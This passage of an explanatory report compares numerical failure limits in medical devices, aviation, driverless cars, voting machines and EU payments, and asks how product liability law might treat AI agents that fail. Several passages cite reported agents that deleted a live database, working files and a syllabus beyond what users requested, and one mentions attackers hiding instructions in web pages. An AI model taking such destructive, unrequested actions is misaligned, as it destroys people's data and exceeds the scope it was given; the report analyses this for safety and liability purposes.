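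Georg Heidenreich, who followed the discussions in the standard's working group, told the institute that the assumption applied only to choosing a safety class, not to judging whether a risk was acceptable. The 2015 amendment made this explicit. When manufacturers choose a safety class, they still assume that the software will fail, but they can use realistic probabilities when they estimate risk.

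In that amendment, IEC (2015) defines three classes by the harm that a failure could cause after counting risk controls outside the software:

| Class | Remaining risk after external controls |
|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk |
| B | Unacceptable risk of an injury that is not serious |
| C | Unacceptable risk of death or serious injury |

The pump's dosing software would start in class C, which has the most development requirements. If an independent limiter made a serious overdose impossible, the software could move to class B, or to class A if the remaining risk were acceptable. This kind of external control can be hardware, a separate software system or a medical procedure, but cleaner code in the dosing software would not change its class.

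Agent makers could borrow this assumption when they decide on permissions. They would assume that the agent will at some point take the worst action open to it, then ask what outside the model would limit the damage. They wouldn't need a failure rate for this, but they would still need to measure one to learn how often users will suffer the smaller harms that get through.

Realistic failure probabilities are hard to find even for ordinary software. The Johner Institute suggests that newly written software should fail in at most one use in 100 if its developers follow good practice and their tests run nearly all of the code. It expects software with a good record in service to fail in at most one use in 1,000. The institute warns that published defect rates don't prove anything about a particular product. These rules of thumb would be even less reliable for a language model, which runs much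 the same code whatever the user asks. A test suite can therefore run all of the code and still miss most of the ways the model goes wrong.

A second edition of IEC 62304 is in preparation. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a draft that replaces the three classes with two levels of development rigour, merging classes B and C, and widens the scope to health software and AI. The committee then received almost 1,500 comments. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that a second committee draft was due within weeks and that the new edition might not be published until 2029. An earlier draft kept the assumption that software will fail.

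### One in a million for sterile devices

Some device rules do set numerical limits, and the best-known is for sterility. The Medical Device Regulation itself only requires that devices sold as sterile be sterile and that manufacturers use validated methods. The number comes from a European standard, EN 556-1. Under its general rule, a device sterilised in its final packaging may be labelled "sterile" only if the theoretical probability of a living microorganism on it (the sterility assurance level) is at most 1 in a million.

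Nobody could confirm such a rate by opening packages and looking for bacteria, because even a million packages would contain only one failure on average. Manufacturers rely instead on a regularity in how microbes die. Under constant conditions, each further interval of length D kills about 90% of the survivors. If an item starts with N0 microbes, the expected number left after time t is

N = N0 × 10^(−t/D)

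An item with 1,000 microbes needs nine tenfold reductions to reach a one-in-a-million (10^-6) chance that a microbe survives. If D, the time each tenfold reduction takes, is two minutes, the treatment takes 18 minutes. The manufacturer can measure D in shorter treatments, where enough microbes survive to count, and extrapolate.

A manufacturer that sells 100 million syringes at exactly this limit should expect about 100 to be non-sterile. Far fewer patients would become infected, because a single surviving microbe usually does no harm. In ISO 14971's notation, the limit applies to P1.

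AI agents have no established equivalent of the killing curve. Doubling the number of safety checks may not square the probability of failure, because the same cause can make several checks fail together. A maker that has measured a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore can't extrapolate to 1 in a million the way a steriliser can.

### Small and dangerous errors in glucose monitors

A continuous glucose monitor estimates blood sugar using a sensor under the skin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets explicit limits on how wrong the estimates can be for "integrated" monitors, which can send their readings to other devices, including automatic insulin pumps. FDA first imposed these limits in March 2018, when it authorised the Dexcom G6. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) added them to the federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1355.

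The manufacturer has to run a clinical study that compares the monitor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. For adults, the results must meet these minimum accuracy rates:

| Monitor's reading | Close to the blood value | Not wildly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
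| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |

Over the whole range, more than 87% of readings must also be within 20% of the blood value. It isn't enough for the study's own percentages to exceed these floors. The lower one-sided 95% confidence bound has to exceed them, which leaves a margin for luck. For a floor of 99%, a study with 1,000 independent readings could contain four large errors but not five, even though five would still mean 99.5% accuracy. (Readings from one sensor are not really independent, so an actual study needs a more careful calculation.)

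The study must contain no case in which the monitor reads below 70 while the blood value is above 180, or reads above 180 while the blood value is below 70. The second error could be fatal, because a person whose blood sugar is 60 but whose monitor shows 200 may take insulin, or a pump may deliver it automatically, and the insulin would lower their blood sugar further.

FDA also limits errors in the trend. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is actually falling by more than 2 mg/dL per minute, and the same limit applies in the other direction. A fairly accurate reading can still prompt the wrong treatment if the trend is backwards.

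The rule tolerates small errors in up to almost 30% of mid-range readings, large errors in 1% or 2%, and no complete reversals. It classifies errors mainly by what the user or pump is likely to do next, so a device that produces a reversal fails even if its average accuracy is good. The dividing lines are imperfect, though. A reading of 120 when the true value is 60 could lead someone to ignore dangerously low blood sugar, yet it counts toward the 1% allowance instead of being prohibited.

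The ban is also weaker than it looks because it has no confidence bound. Even if a study found no reversals among 1,000 independent low readings, the true reversal rate could still be about 3 in 1,000.

Even a 1% rate of large errors would be far too high for many agent actions. The Dexcom G6 glucose monitor takes 288 readings a day, one every five minutes, so at that rate it would make about three large errors daily. Most would probably do little harm, because another reading soon follows and the user may not have acted on the first. But when an agent makes a mistaken bank transfer, the money has already moved by the time anyone checks. Agent makers would do better to copy the rule's structure than its percentages.

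### Planned changes to AI devices

A test result applies to the version tested, and AI models change often. A significant change to a device's software normally needs a new FDA submission. Since December 2022, American law has let FDA approve some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". Under FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If an update fails the tests in the plan, the manufacturer can't release it under that approval.

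Broader draft guidance from January 2025 covers AI devices from design to monitoring after sale. It sets no general maximum error rate, so the acceptable rate still depends on the device and its use.

The EU's AI Act has a comparable provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Substantial modifications require a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. How the Act will apply to medical devices is less settled. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December, would simplify the device regulations and amend the Act's list of related product laws.

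A change control plan for an office agent might let the maker switch to a new language model only after repeating a fixed set of tests, with a separate pass mark for each level of severity.

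## Numerical ceilings in aviation, driving, voting and payments

Medical device makers mostly choose their own limits, but in some other fields the regulator publishes a numerical limit. Aviation rules set it in failures per flight hour, American voting standards in misread ballot positions, and EU payment rules in euros lost to fraud. UK law compares driverless cars with human drivers instead of setting a fixed number.

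### One in a billion per flight hour

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States. It sorts failure conditions by severity and allows the worse ones less often. A failure condition is the effect that one or more failures have on the aircraft, such as the loss of all braking. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits for airliners and other large aircraft:

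| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or physical discomfort for passengers | About 10^-3 |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | About 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | About 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10^-9 |

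The limit of 10^-9, or one in a billion, applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, although people often quote it as if it covered the whole aircraft. The FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times higher, so the limit is approximate. The imaginary office agent takes 40 actions an hour and fails dangerously on 1 in 10,000, or about once in 250 hours, which is too often even for failures that aviation classes as minor.

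The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all such faults together should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every hazard proved impractical, so in later rules they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

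10^-6 × 0.1 / 100 = 10^-9

The figure of 100 was a working assumption. The FAA has kept the resulting limit because aircraft designed under it and its accompanying rules have had an acceptable safety record. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the EU's aviation regulator plans to apply the same limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

An agent maker that copied this method would need to know roughly how many ways its agent could fail catastrophically, but nobody has a complete list. If there were 10,000 ways instead of 100, and each were exactly as likely as the limit allows, the total risk would be 100 times what the regulators intended.

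Aircraft designers must assume that any single part or connection will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. A valve that fails once in 10 billion hours therefore still needs a backup if losing it would cause a crash. Two independent parts that each fail once in 100,000 hours could be acceptable if somebody notices when the first one fails, because the chance of losing both in the same hour is about 10^-10. The FAA makes narrow exceptions, for example when a failure would be catastrophic only in conditions whose probability is extremely remote.

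This rule is easier to apply to agents than the number is. Replit's agent could delete a live database with a single command. If losing the database counted as catastrophic, the design would need an independent protection, such as a backup the agent cannot delete, however rarely the agent issued that command.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers can't show compliance through flight testing alone. They also draw fault trees, which trace a catastrophe back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and check for common-cause failures. For complex electronics and software, the FAA also relies on controls over the development process, much as IEC 61508 does. A calculated probability of 10^-9 per hour is still not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The American rule for propellers, in CustomsMobile's copy, states that "absolute proof is not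 possible" for probabilities around 10^-8 per hour and requires engineers to rely on judgement, experience and sound design as well.

The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of flight crew errors. Manufacturers may still count on a crew's response in safety assessments if it doesn't require exceptional skill or interfere with other safety tasks. An agent maker that relies on users to catch mistakes has a similar problem quantifying user error, and its users have much less training than pilots.

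The FAA won't approve a design unless the manufacturer shows compliance. It can also order changes to aircraft already in service. One crash does not prove that a design exceeded the limits, because they are not accident-rate goals.

### Driving at least as well as a careful person

Car parts have numerical limits too. According to Zamalloa-Chion's list of safety thresholds, the car industry's standard ISO 26262 allows about 10^-8 random hardware failures per hour in a system that controls the brakes on all four wheels. But an automated car can drive badly even when its brakes work, and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets its standard for driving by comparison with human drivers.

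Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and Britain's roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The government will use the principles to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, which is a condition of authorisation.

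A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average crash rate includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A vehicle could therefore beat the average and still be worse than a careful person. British criminal law already makes it an offence to drive below the standard of a competent and careful driver.

The UK government has not yet decided how to measure this. In 2025 it asked for evidence on how to describe the standard and measure performance, and it has since consulted on a draft (UK government, *Automated Vehicles*). It aims to have the secondary legislation in place by the second half of 2027 (UK government, *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*). Regulators will be able to monitor safety data after authorisation and enforce compliance, and a separate body will investigate incidents. Companies that fail to disclose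 safety data can face criminal penalties, according to the law firm Shoosmiths.

Much of the evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, an American robotaxi company. By the end of March 2026 its cars had covered more than 220 million miles with no human driver: about 81 million in Phoenix, 67 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 52 million in Los Angeles, 16 million in Austin and 5 million in Atlanta. Waymo (2026) compared its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas over the same period, regardless of who was at fault:

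| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 94% |
| Any airbag deployed | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 82% |

The first reduction amounts to 47 fewer crashes on Waymo's dashboard. That implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 50, or one every 74 million miles instead of one every 4.4 million. With only 3 crashes, chance could have noticeably affected the size of the reduction. A rough 95% confidence interval calculated from those two counts runs from 82% to 99%. The real uncertainty is wider because this calculation treats the human crash rate as exactly known, but chance is still very unlikely to explain the whole difference. The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker because fatal crashes are even rarer.

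Waymo produced these figures itself, but Quartz (2026) notes that the research has been peer reviewed and that federal authorities receive the fleet's crash reports. A more important limitation is that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, so the results may not hold on a rural road in snow. The figures also compare Waymo with average drivers, who are easier to beat than the careful drivers in the British standard. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, for example, Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 64% against them, which would still comfortably meet the standard.

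Driverless cars can also fail in new ways even when they injure fewer people on average. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) described public concern about odd incidents despite the good overall figures. Suppose human drivers in a city would injure 100 people a year, one of them a wheelchair user. A driverless fleet would injure only 18, but 5 of them would be wheelchair users, because its software sometimes fails to recognise wheelchairs. The fleet would make the city much safer overall but put wheelchair users in more danger. A faulty update could also affect every car on the same day, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately.

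This is a good reason to count crashes by type and by victim, but not to ban the fleet, since a ban would lead to 82 more injuries a year. According to the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS, 2024), the British government planned a fairness principle to stop automated vehicles from making things worse for vulnerable road users. Waymo's dashboard breaks down results by type of road user, showing 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. Such figures can still miss harm to a group that isn't counted separately.

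Another solution is to limit the risk to the most exposed person as well as the total risk. American rules for rocket launches do this, with limits for the public of 1 in 10,000 per launch overall and 1 in a million for the most exposed person, according to Zamalloa-Chion.

The maker of an AI agent could similarly try to show that its agent makes fewer dangerous mistakes than a careful office worker. The maker would need to know how often people make the same mistakes, but few offices record misdirected emails as thoroughly as police record serious crashes.

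### One misread in ten million ballot positions

The Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires voting systems in federal elections to meet the error rate in the federal standards in force when it passed. A scanner can err at any ballot position, meaning a place on the ballot where a voter can make a mark, by missing a mark or registering one that isn't there.

That error rate, which the next version of the standards repeated, had two parts. EAC (2023), a decision by the US Election Assistance Commission, quotes them as a target of at most one error in 10 million ballot positions and a maximum of one in 500,000 during testing. If 100,000 people each cast a ballot with 100 positions, a system that just met the target would misread about one position in the whole election.

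To pass without any errors, a system had to read 1,549,703 positions correctly for each processing function. This number matches a standard statistical test that accepts a 5% risk of passing a system at the worse rate and a 5% risk of rejecting one at the target:

ln(0.95/0.05) / (1/500,000 − 1/10,000,000) ≈ 1.55 million

A system that misread one position in 500,000 would have about a 4.5% chance of reading that many positions without an error. A system at the target error rate would have an 86% chance. The test could therefore catch a system with 20 times the target error rate, but it could not show that a system met the target.

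The current standard is version 2.0 of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines. *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), by the voting machine maker ES&S, describes version 2.1 as still under review in October 2026. Version 2.0 uses the old target to set the size of the test, so a system must read and count at least 10 million ballot positions with no errors.

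This is much stricter, because a system with a true error rate of one in 10 million would have met the old target but would now fail about 63% of the time. Passing doesn't prove that the error rate is that low, though, because a system with three times that rate would still pass about 5% of the time. A single error also fails the system however many positions the laboratory uses, so manufacturers have little reason to want a longer test.

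The 10 million positions can be spread over all the devices in a system, and the EAC sets no minimum per device. The testing laboratory proposes how to divide them, and the EAC must approve the proposal. A rarely used scanner could therefore contribute only a small part of the evidence. After a modification, the laboratory decides whether the system needs new accuracy tests.

A system that fails does not receive federal certification. The guidelines are voluntary under federal law, but many states have adopted them under their own laws, so they considerably influence what manufacturers build, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems*.

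Reading ballots suits this kind of test unusually well because the machine repeats one small task and the laboratory knows the right answer every time. An agent's actions vary far more, so ten million correctly sent calendar invitations would be little evidence of how it handles a folder of links to live data.

### Payment fraud limits that fall as the amount rises

EU law normally requires "strong customer authentication" for electronic payments, which means checking at least two independent things, such as a password and possession of a phone. A bank or other payment provider can skip this check for an online payment that its monitoring considers low-risk, but only if its fraud rate is low enough. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives these maximum fraud rates in Delegated Regulation 2018/389:

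| Payment of up to | Cards | Credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Providers cannot use this exemption for payments above €500. A provider's fraud rate covers all its remote payments of the same type, not only those in one row of the table. The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains that to exempt a €100 card payment, a provider needs a fraud rate for card payments of 0.13% or less. A provider at 0.05% could exempt card payments of up to €250, but a €300 payment would need the full check.

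The rate is a share of the value of payments, not of their number. The provider divides the value of all unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments over 90 days, including any money it later recovered, by the value of all remote payments of that type. If there were 999 genuine payments of €20 and one fraudulent payment of €500, the fraud rate by number would be 0.1%, low enough for the first card limit, but the rate by value would be 2.4%, about 19 times that limit.

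The limits fall as payments get larger, so the expected loss per payment doesn't grow in proportion to the amount. If fraud were equally common at every amount, a provider exactly at the limits would expect to lose 13 cents on a €100 card payment, 15 cents on a €250 payment and 5 cents on a €500 payment. The third limit therefore allows about a third of the expected loss that each of the first two allows.

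Like the agent safety score from Rabanser and colleagues, measuring by value combines frequency and severity in one number. This is easier to defend for a bank's losses, which add up in euros. But the rate treats one customer who loses €500 the same as 250 customers who lose €2 each. It would also be hard to use for deleted files or disclosed secrets, which have no agreed price.

Providers must document their calculations, have them audited and make the results available to regulators on request. A provider whose rate exceeds a limit must report this immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. If the rate stays over the limit for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption for that type and size of payment. It can resume once its rate has been at or below the limit for one quarter and it has notified the regulator and supplied the evidence. Until then,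 its customers can still pay but must authenticate fully.

The payments model may be the most useful of the four for agents. An agent's measured failure rate would determine which actions it could take without asking. If the rate got worse, the agent would have to ask for confirmation again but could keep operating. The maker could start with small purchases and move to larger ones if the failure rate was low enough. Agents would need a different measure of failure, though, because the payment rules count fraud and unauthorised payments. Those figures might not include a wrong flight that an agent booked with its user's permission. Who should pay for that mistake is a separate legal question.

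The 2018 limits still apply, but they could change under the EU's new Payment Services Regulation. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. Parliament still has to vote, so the text isn't yet law, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The lawyers Zammit and Savona say the agreed text keeps an exemption based on transaction risk. The EBA will set the detailed criteria. Its new technical standards are due 12 months after the Regulation enters into force, according to *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026* (Sartor and Orban, 2026). The law firm Arthur Cox says most of the Regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably in late 2028.

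## When a rare failure makes a product defective in Europe and the UK

Under product liability law, an injured person can claim compensation from a manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless. The person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered a kind of loss the law covers, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Neither EU nor UK law sets a failure rate above which a product is defective, and judges have disagreed about how much it matters that a failure was rare, known or impossible to prevent.

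### What the new EU rules cover

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 rules for products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules. The original cut-off was 9 December, but a correction moved it a day earlier, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

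Software is a product under the new Directive whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud, and AI systems are among the listed examples. The developer counts as the manufacturer. If a start-up builds its agent on another company's language model, the model is probably a component, and a consumer harmed by a defect in the model could claim full compensation from either company.

The Directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a paid agent is liable for the software's defects. Information is also not a product under the Directive, so a reader can't use it to claim for a mistake in an e-book. A chatbot's bad advice might fall under this exclusion. A claim is easier to bring when an agent deletes a folder, because the software does the damage itself.

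An agent launched before the cut-off could come under the new rules through an update, because the Directive treats a substantially modified product as new. Where product safety law sets no test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk or alters the hazard. Replacing an agent's language model might therefore be a substantial modification for one maker but not for another whose first risk assessment had planned for the change.

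The Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other member states had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known public progress. Germany's government bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), was among the most advanced drafts, and Reed Smith expected parliament to adopt it in the autumn.

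Some countries will almost certainly miss the deadline. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) shows that Bulgaria's draft had not reached parliament by 27 November, and that Austria had finished consulting on a draft but had not introduced a bill. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively if parliament adopts it late. Consumers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company, so those in a country that misses the deadline may have only the old national rules for now.

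Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The rest of the UK need not.

### Which losses count

Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive. The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The coverage of data is new, and it drops the €500 threshold that the old rules applied to property damage.

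Data used for professional purposes is excluded, even if the owner also uses it privately, but property is excluded only if it is used exclusively for work. A laptop used for both work and family is therefore covered, while a spreadsheet used for both is not.

The Directive also excludes pure economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury or from damage to property or data, such as the price of a flight booked by mistake. A victim can't claim under the Directive for a privacy breach alone, but may have a claim under data protection law.

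Under these exclusions, the new Directive would cover a consumer's deleted family photos, but probably not the business database that Replit's agent deleted, the developer's working files that Claude Code deleted, or the law professor's deleted syllabus. This would be true even if all three agents were defective and had reached the market after the cut-off.

Even then, the compensation might be small. The owner can claim the cost of recovering the photos, but usually has no material loss if a free backup exists. National law determines whether the owner can also claim for the distress of losing irreplaceable photos.

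### What people are entitled to expect

A product is defective if it is less safe than a person is "entitled to expect" or than the law requires. The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the injured user expected. Even if everyone became resigned to agents losing files now and then, a court could still decide that the public was entitled to expect better.

Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product, how people can be expected to use it, whether it can learn after sale, and which safety requirements are relevant. An older product is not defective just because a better one exists. If a product is meant to prevent damage, courts also consider whether it did. This could apply to a monitor sold to block agents' destructive commands.

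A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that the agent may make mistakes would not be a complete defence. Reasonably foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as a lapse in concentration by someone operating a machine. That may well include a user approving an agent's fortieth request of the hour without reading it.

Recital 32 seems to be written with AI in mind. Under it, makers who design a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should stay liable when that behaviour does harm. This helps a claimant but probably doesn't decide the case. Taken literally, the recital would make the failure rate irrelevant, but recitals only help courts interpret the binding articles, which still require the product to be defective. The passage also follows a sentence about products that learn after sale, whereas many agents behave unpredictably without learning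 anything new.

### Proof and defences

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The Directive makes this easier by requiring courts to presume some of these facts in certain situations. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The maker withholds its log of the agent's actions |
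| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The agent keeps no log although the law requires one |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | The agent erases a disk when asked to rename a photo |
| The damage is typical of a proven defect | Causation | An agent known to follow links into live folders deletes linked photos |
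| Proof is excessively difficult, and the defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Nobody outside the company can explain the agent's choice |

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one applies particularly to complex technology, and the European Parliament and Council name machine learning as an example. The claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works or why its workings make the case hard to prove. This helps most when the cause of a failure is unclear. It helps less when the two sides agree on what the agent did but dispute how safe it had to be, because a court that understood the model better would still have to decide whether one deletion in 100,000 actions is too many.

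The maker also has what lawyers often call the development risk defence. It escapes liability if it proves that even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. A maker that can still send out updates remains in control, so for an agent in the cloud, the relevant knowledge includes whatever people have learned since the launch. After the reported deletions of 2025 and 2026, a maker could hardly argue that nobody knew agents sometimes delete the wrong files, but it might argue that nobody could have found the particular request that triggered this deletion.

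Countries can remove this defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith, while Germany is keeping it except for genetically engineered products.

Under the Directive, a contract can't cap compensation, so a $100 limit like the one in Replit's terms would have no effect on a covered claim. If an attacker exploits a weakness that makes an agent defective, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page, the attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce what the maker owes the user. The user's own negligence can reduce that amount, and makers will probably argue that failing to keep backups is negligent.

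### Pacemakers that had not failed

In *Boston Scientific*, a 2015 case under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered pacemakers with an increased risk of failure. Two patients in Germany had received the same model around 2000. About five years later, the manufacturer warned that the model might not be safe, and surgeons replaced both devices. Nobody had shown that either was faulty. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH*, the patients' insurer still claimed the cost of the operations, relying on expert evidence that the model was 17 to 20 times as likely as normal to fail early. A parallel case concerned implanted defibrillators.

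The company replied that no pacemaker is guaranteed to be completely safe and that the relevant expectations were those of medical specialists. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which referred the case, was inclined to focus on the patient's expectations instead. It thought a patient whose health depends on a pacemaker could expect almost no margin of error.

The Court of Justice ruled that when products in a group have a potential defect, a national court may treat every product in the group as defective without proof that the particular one is faulty. The cost of replacing a suspect pacemaker could count as damage caused by personal injury.

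The lawyer Lucas Bergkamp objected that the court named no baseline. The insurer's evidence was of a risk at least 17 times as high as normal, but the ruling doesn't indicate whether two or five times the normal rate would also have been too high, so a manufacturer can't use it to set a failure target. This is a fair criticism of the ruling as guidance, but a weaker criticism of its result, because the German court had asked specifically about devices with a "significantly increased risk of failure". The Court of Justice could leave the measurement to national courts.

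Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the ruling in June 2015. It upheld the claim over the pacemakers but returned the defibrillator case to a lower court to consider whether switching off a magnetic function would have made surgery unnecessary.

The new Directive keeps the idea in a recital. A court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, and the recital connects this power to especially high-risk products, such as life-sustaining medical devices. The reasoning would fit agents well, since every copy of a version runs the same model. But it would rarely help a user whose files were still intact. The pacemaker patients had a claim before any failure because replacing the device meant surgery, whereas replacing an agent takes only time and money, which would be pure economic loss.

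### Known and unavoidable risks in the English cases

In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still applies the 1985 directive's test, under which a product is defective if it is not as safe as "persons generally are entitled to expect". 2TG (2022), a guide by a London barristers' chambers, quotes a critic who calls this definition "at best circular and at worst empty". Three English judgments show how much it leaves open.

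In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test for identifying infected bags. Mr Justice Burton held that the infected blood was defective anyway. The public had not been told of the risk and was entitled to expect clean blood, so it did not matter that the blood service could not have avoided the infections. The state-of-knowledge defence also failed, because the risk was known even though nobody could detect the virus in a particular bag.

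Burton distinguished standard products, which turn out as the producer intended, from non-standard ones, such as a bag of infected blood. A non-standard product that causes harm is much easier to call defective than a standard one.

Mr Justice Hickinbottom took a more flexible approach in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), after a steel part of a patient's artificial hip broke about three years after surgery. He did not find the distinction between standard and non-standard products useful. In his view, safety is relative, and a court may consider whether the maker could have avoided a risk and how much doing so would have reduced the product's benefits. He found that the hip was not defective.

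In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), a large group of claims over metal-on-metal hips, Mrs Justice Andrews likewise allowed a broad range of considerations. All such hips shed some metal debris, and she held that this was not in itself a defect. The claimants had to prove that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect when it came on the market, and they failed. Legal 500's guide to UK product liability explains that, under *Gee*, a court can still use evidence that emerged after the sale to decide whether the product met that expectation.

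An agent fits awkwardly into Burton's two categories. The copy that deletes the wrong folder is identical to all the others, so the product is standard, but no maker intends that command. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University describes a similar difficulty, which is that courts are used to assessing a product's fixed condition, but products with AI components exhibit "behavior".

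An agent maker's most natural defence is that no known method prevents every mistake. Burton would have treated that as irrelevant. Hickinbottom would have considered it, but he could also have considered that an undo period would have prevented most of the harm cheaply. A maker that left out an obvious safeguard may therefore lose under *Wilkes* as well.

### Hips compared with other hips

The UK Supreme Court considered the Act in a Scottish case, *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics Ltd* (2022). Mr Hastings had received a metal-on-metal hip in 2009 and claimed that it was defective. The judges said that patients were entitled to a hip no less safe than the existing ones, made of other materials, that surgeons would otherwise have used. They were not entitled to absolute safety. By the time of the appeal, the only measure of safety in dispute was the revision rate, the percentage chance that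 a patient will need another operation within a given time.

A statistician gave unchallenged evidence that no reliable data showed the revision rate to be out of line with the benchmarks. Hastings instead pointed to surgeons' concerns, the product's withdrawal from the market and safety notices about it. The court found none of this sufficient, because the surgeons had been worried about metal-on-metal hips in general, the manufacturer had withdrawn the product for commercial reasons, and the statistician's evidence contradicted the figures behind the notices.

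Hastings also argued that the data were so limited that the true revision rate could differ considerably from the estimate. This did not help him, because the claimant has to prove the defect. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) calls *Hastings* the leading authority on the Act and notes that a claimant can't shift the burden to the producer by making a plausible initial case.

A court could reconcile *Hastings* with *Boston Scientific* by holding that an unusually high failure rate can establish a defect if the claimant proves that rate. The insurer in *Boston Scientific* had evidence that the pacemakers had a sharply higher failure rate, but no proof that the individual devices were faulty. Hastings had no reliable evidence that his model of artificial hip failed more often than the alternatives.

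*Hastings* could be bad for agent makers because the court compared the metal-on-metal hip with the older kinds it might have replaced, not with other metal-on-metal hips. A court might similarly compare an agent with a person using an ordinary file manager, which usually moves deleted files to a recycle bin. An agent that deleted files permanently could then be less safe than the alternative, even if it was safer than every rival agent.

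### An agent that deletes a consumer's files once in 100,000 actions

Suppose an agent permanently deletes a consumer's files once in 100,000 actions. A consumer who uses it for 5,000 actions a year has about a 5% chance of losing files that year. With a million such customers, the maker should expect 50,000 deletions a year. In one case, a customer asks the agent to rename some holiday photos, and it instead deletes the folder, which has no backup.

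Under the new Directive, the customer can argue that deleting the photos was an obvious malfunction, because a request to rename photos doesn't permit deleting them. The European Parliament and Council's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. The injured person doesn't have to show how often such bottles explode, and the manufacturer shouldn't escape liability by proving that the other 99,999 were fine. If a low failure rate were enough to rebut the presumption of defectiveness, the makers of very reliable products would hardly ever have to compensate the few people they injured.

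The maker can reply that the bottle had a flaw the others lacked, perhaps a crack, while this agent is the same as every other copy. If one bad deletion shows that the agent is defective, then every copy is defective, and so is every competing agent that ever deletes the wrong file, yet the public can't be entitled to something nobody can make. The maker can add that the presumption for obvious malfunctions exists because nobody disputes the defect in such cases, and here the maker does dispute it. On this argument, the court should look at the product as a whole, including its benefits and how seldom it fails, as the British judges did in the hip cases.

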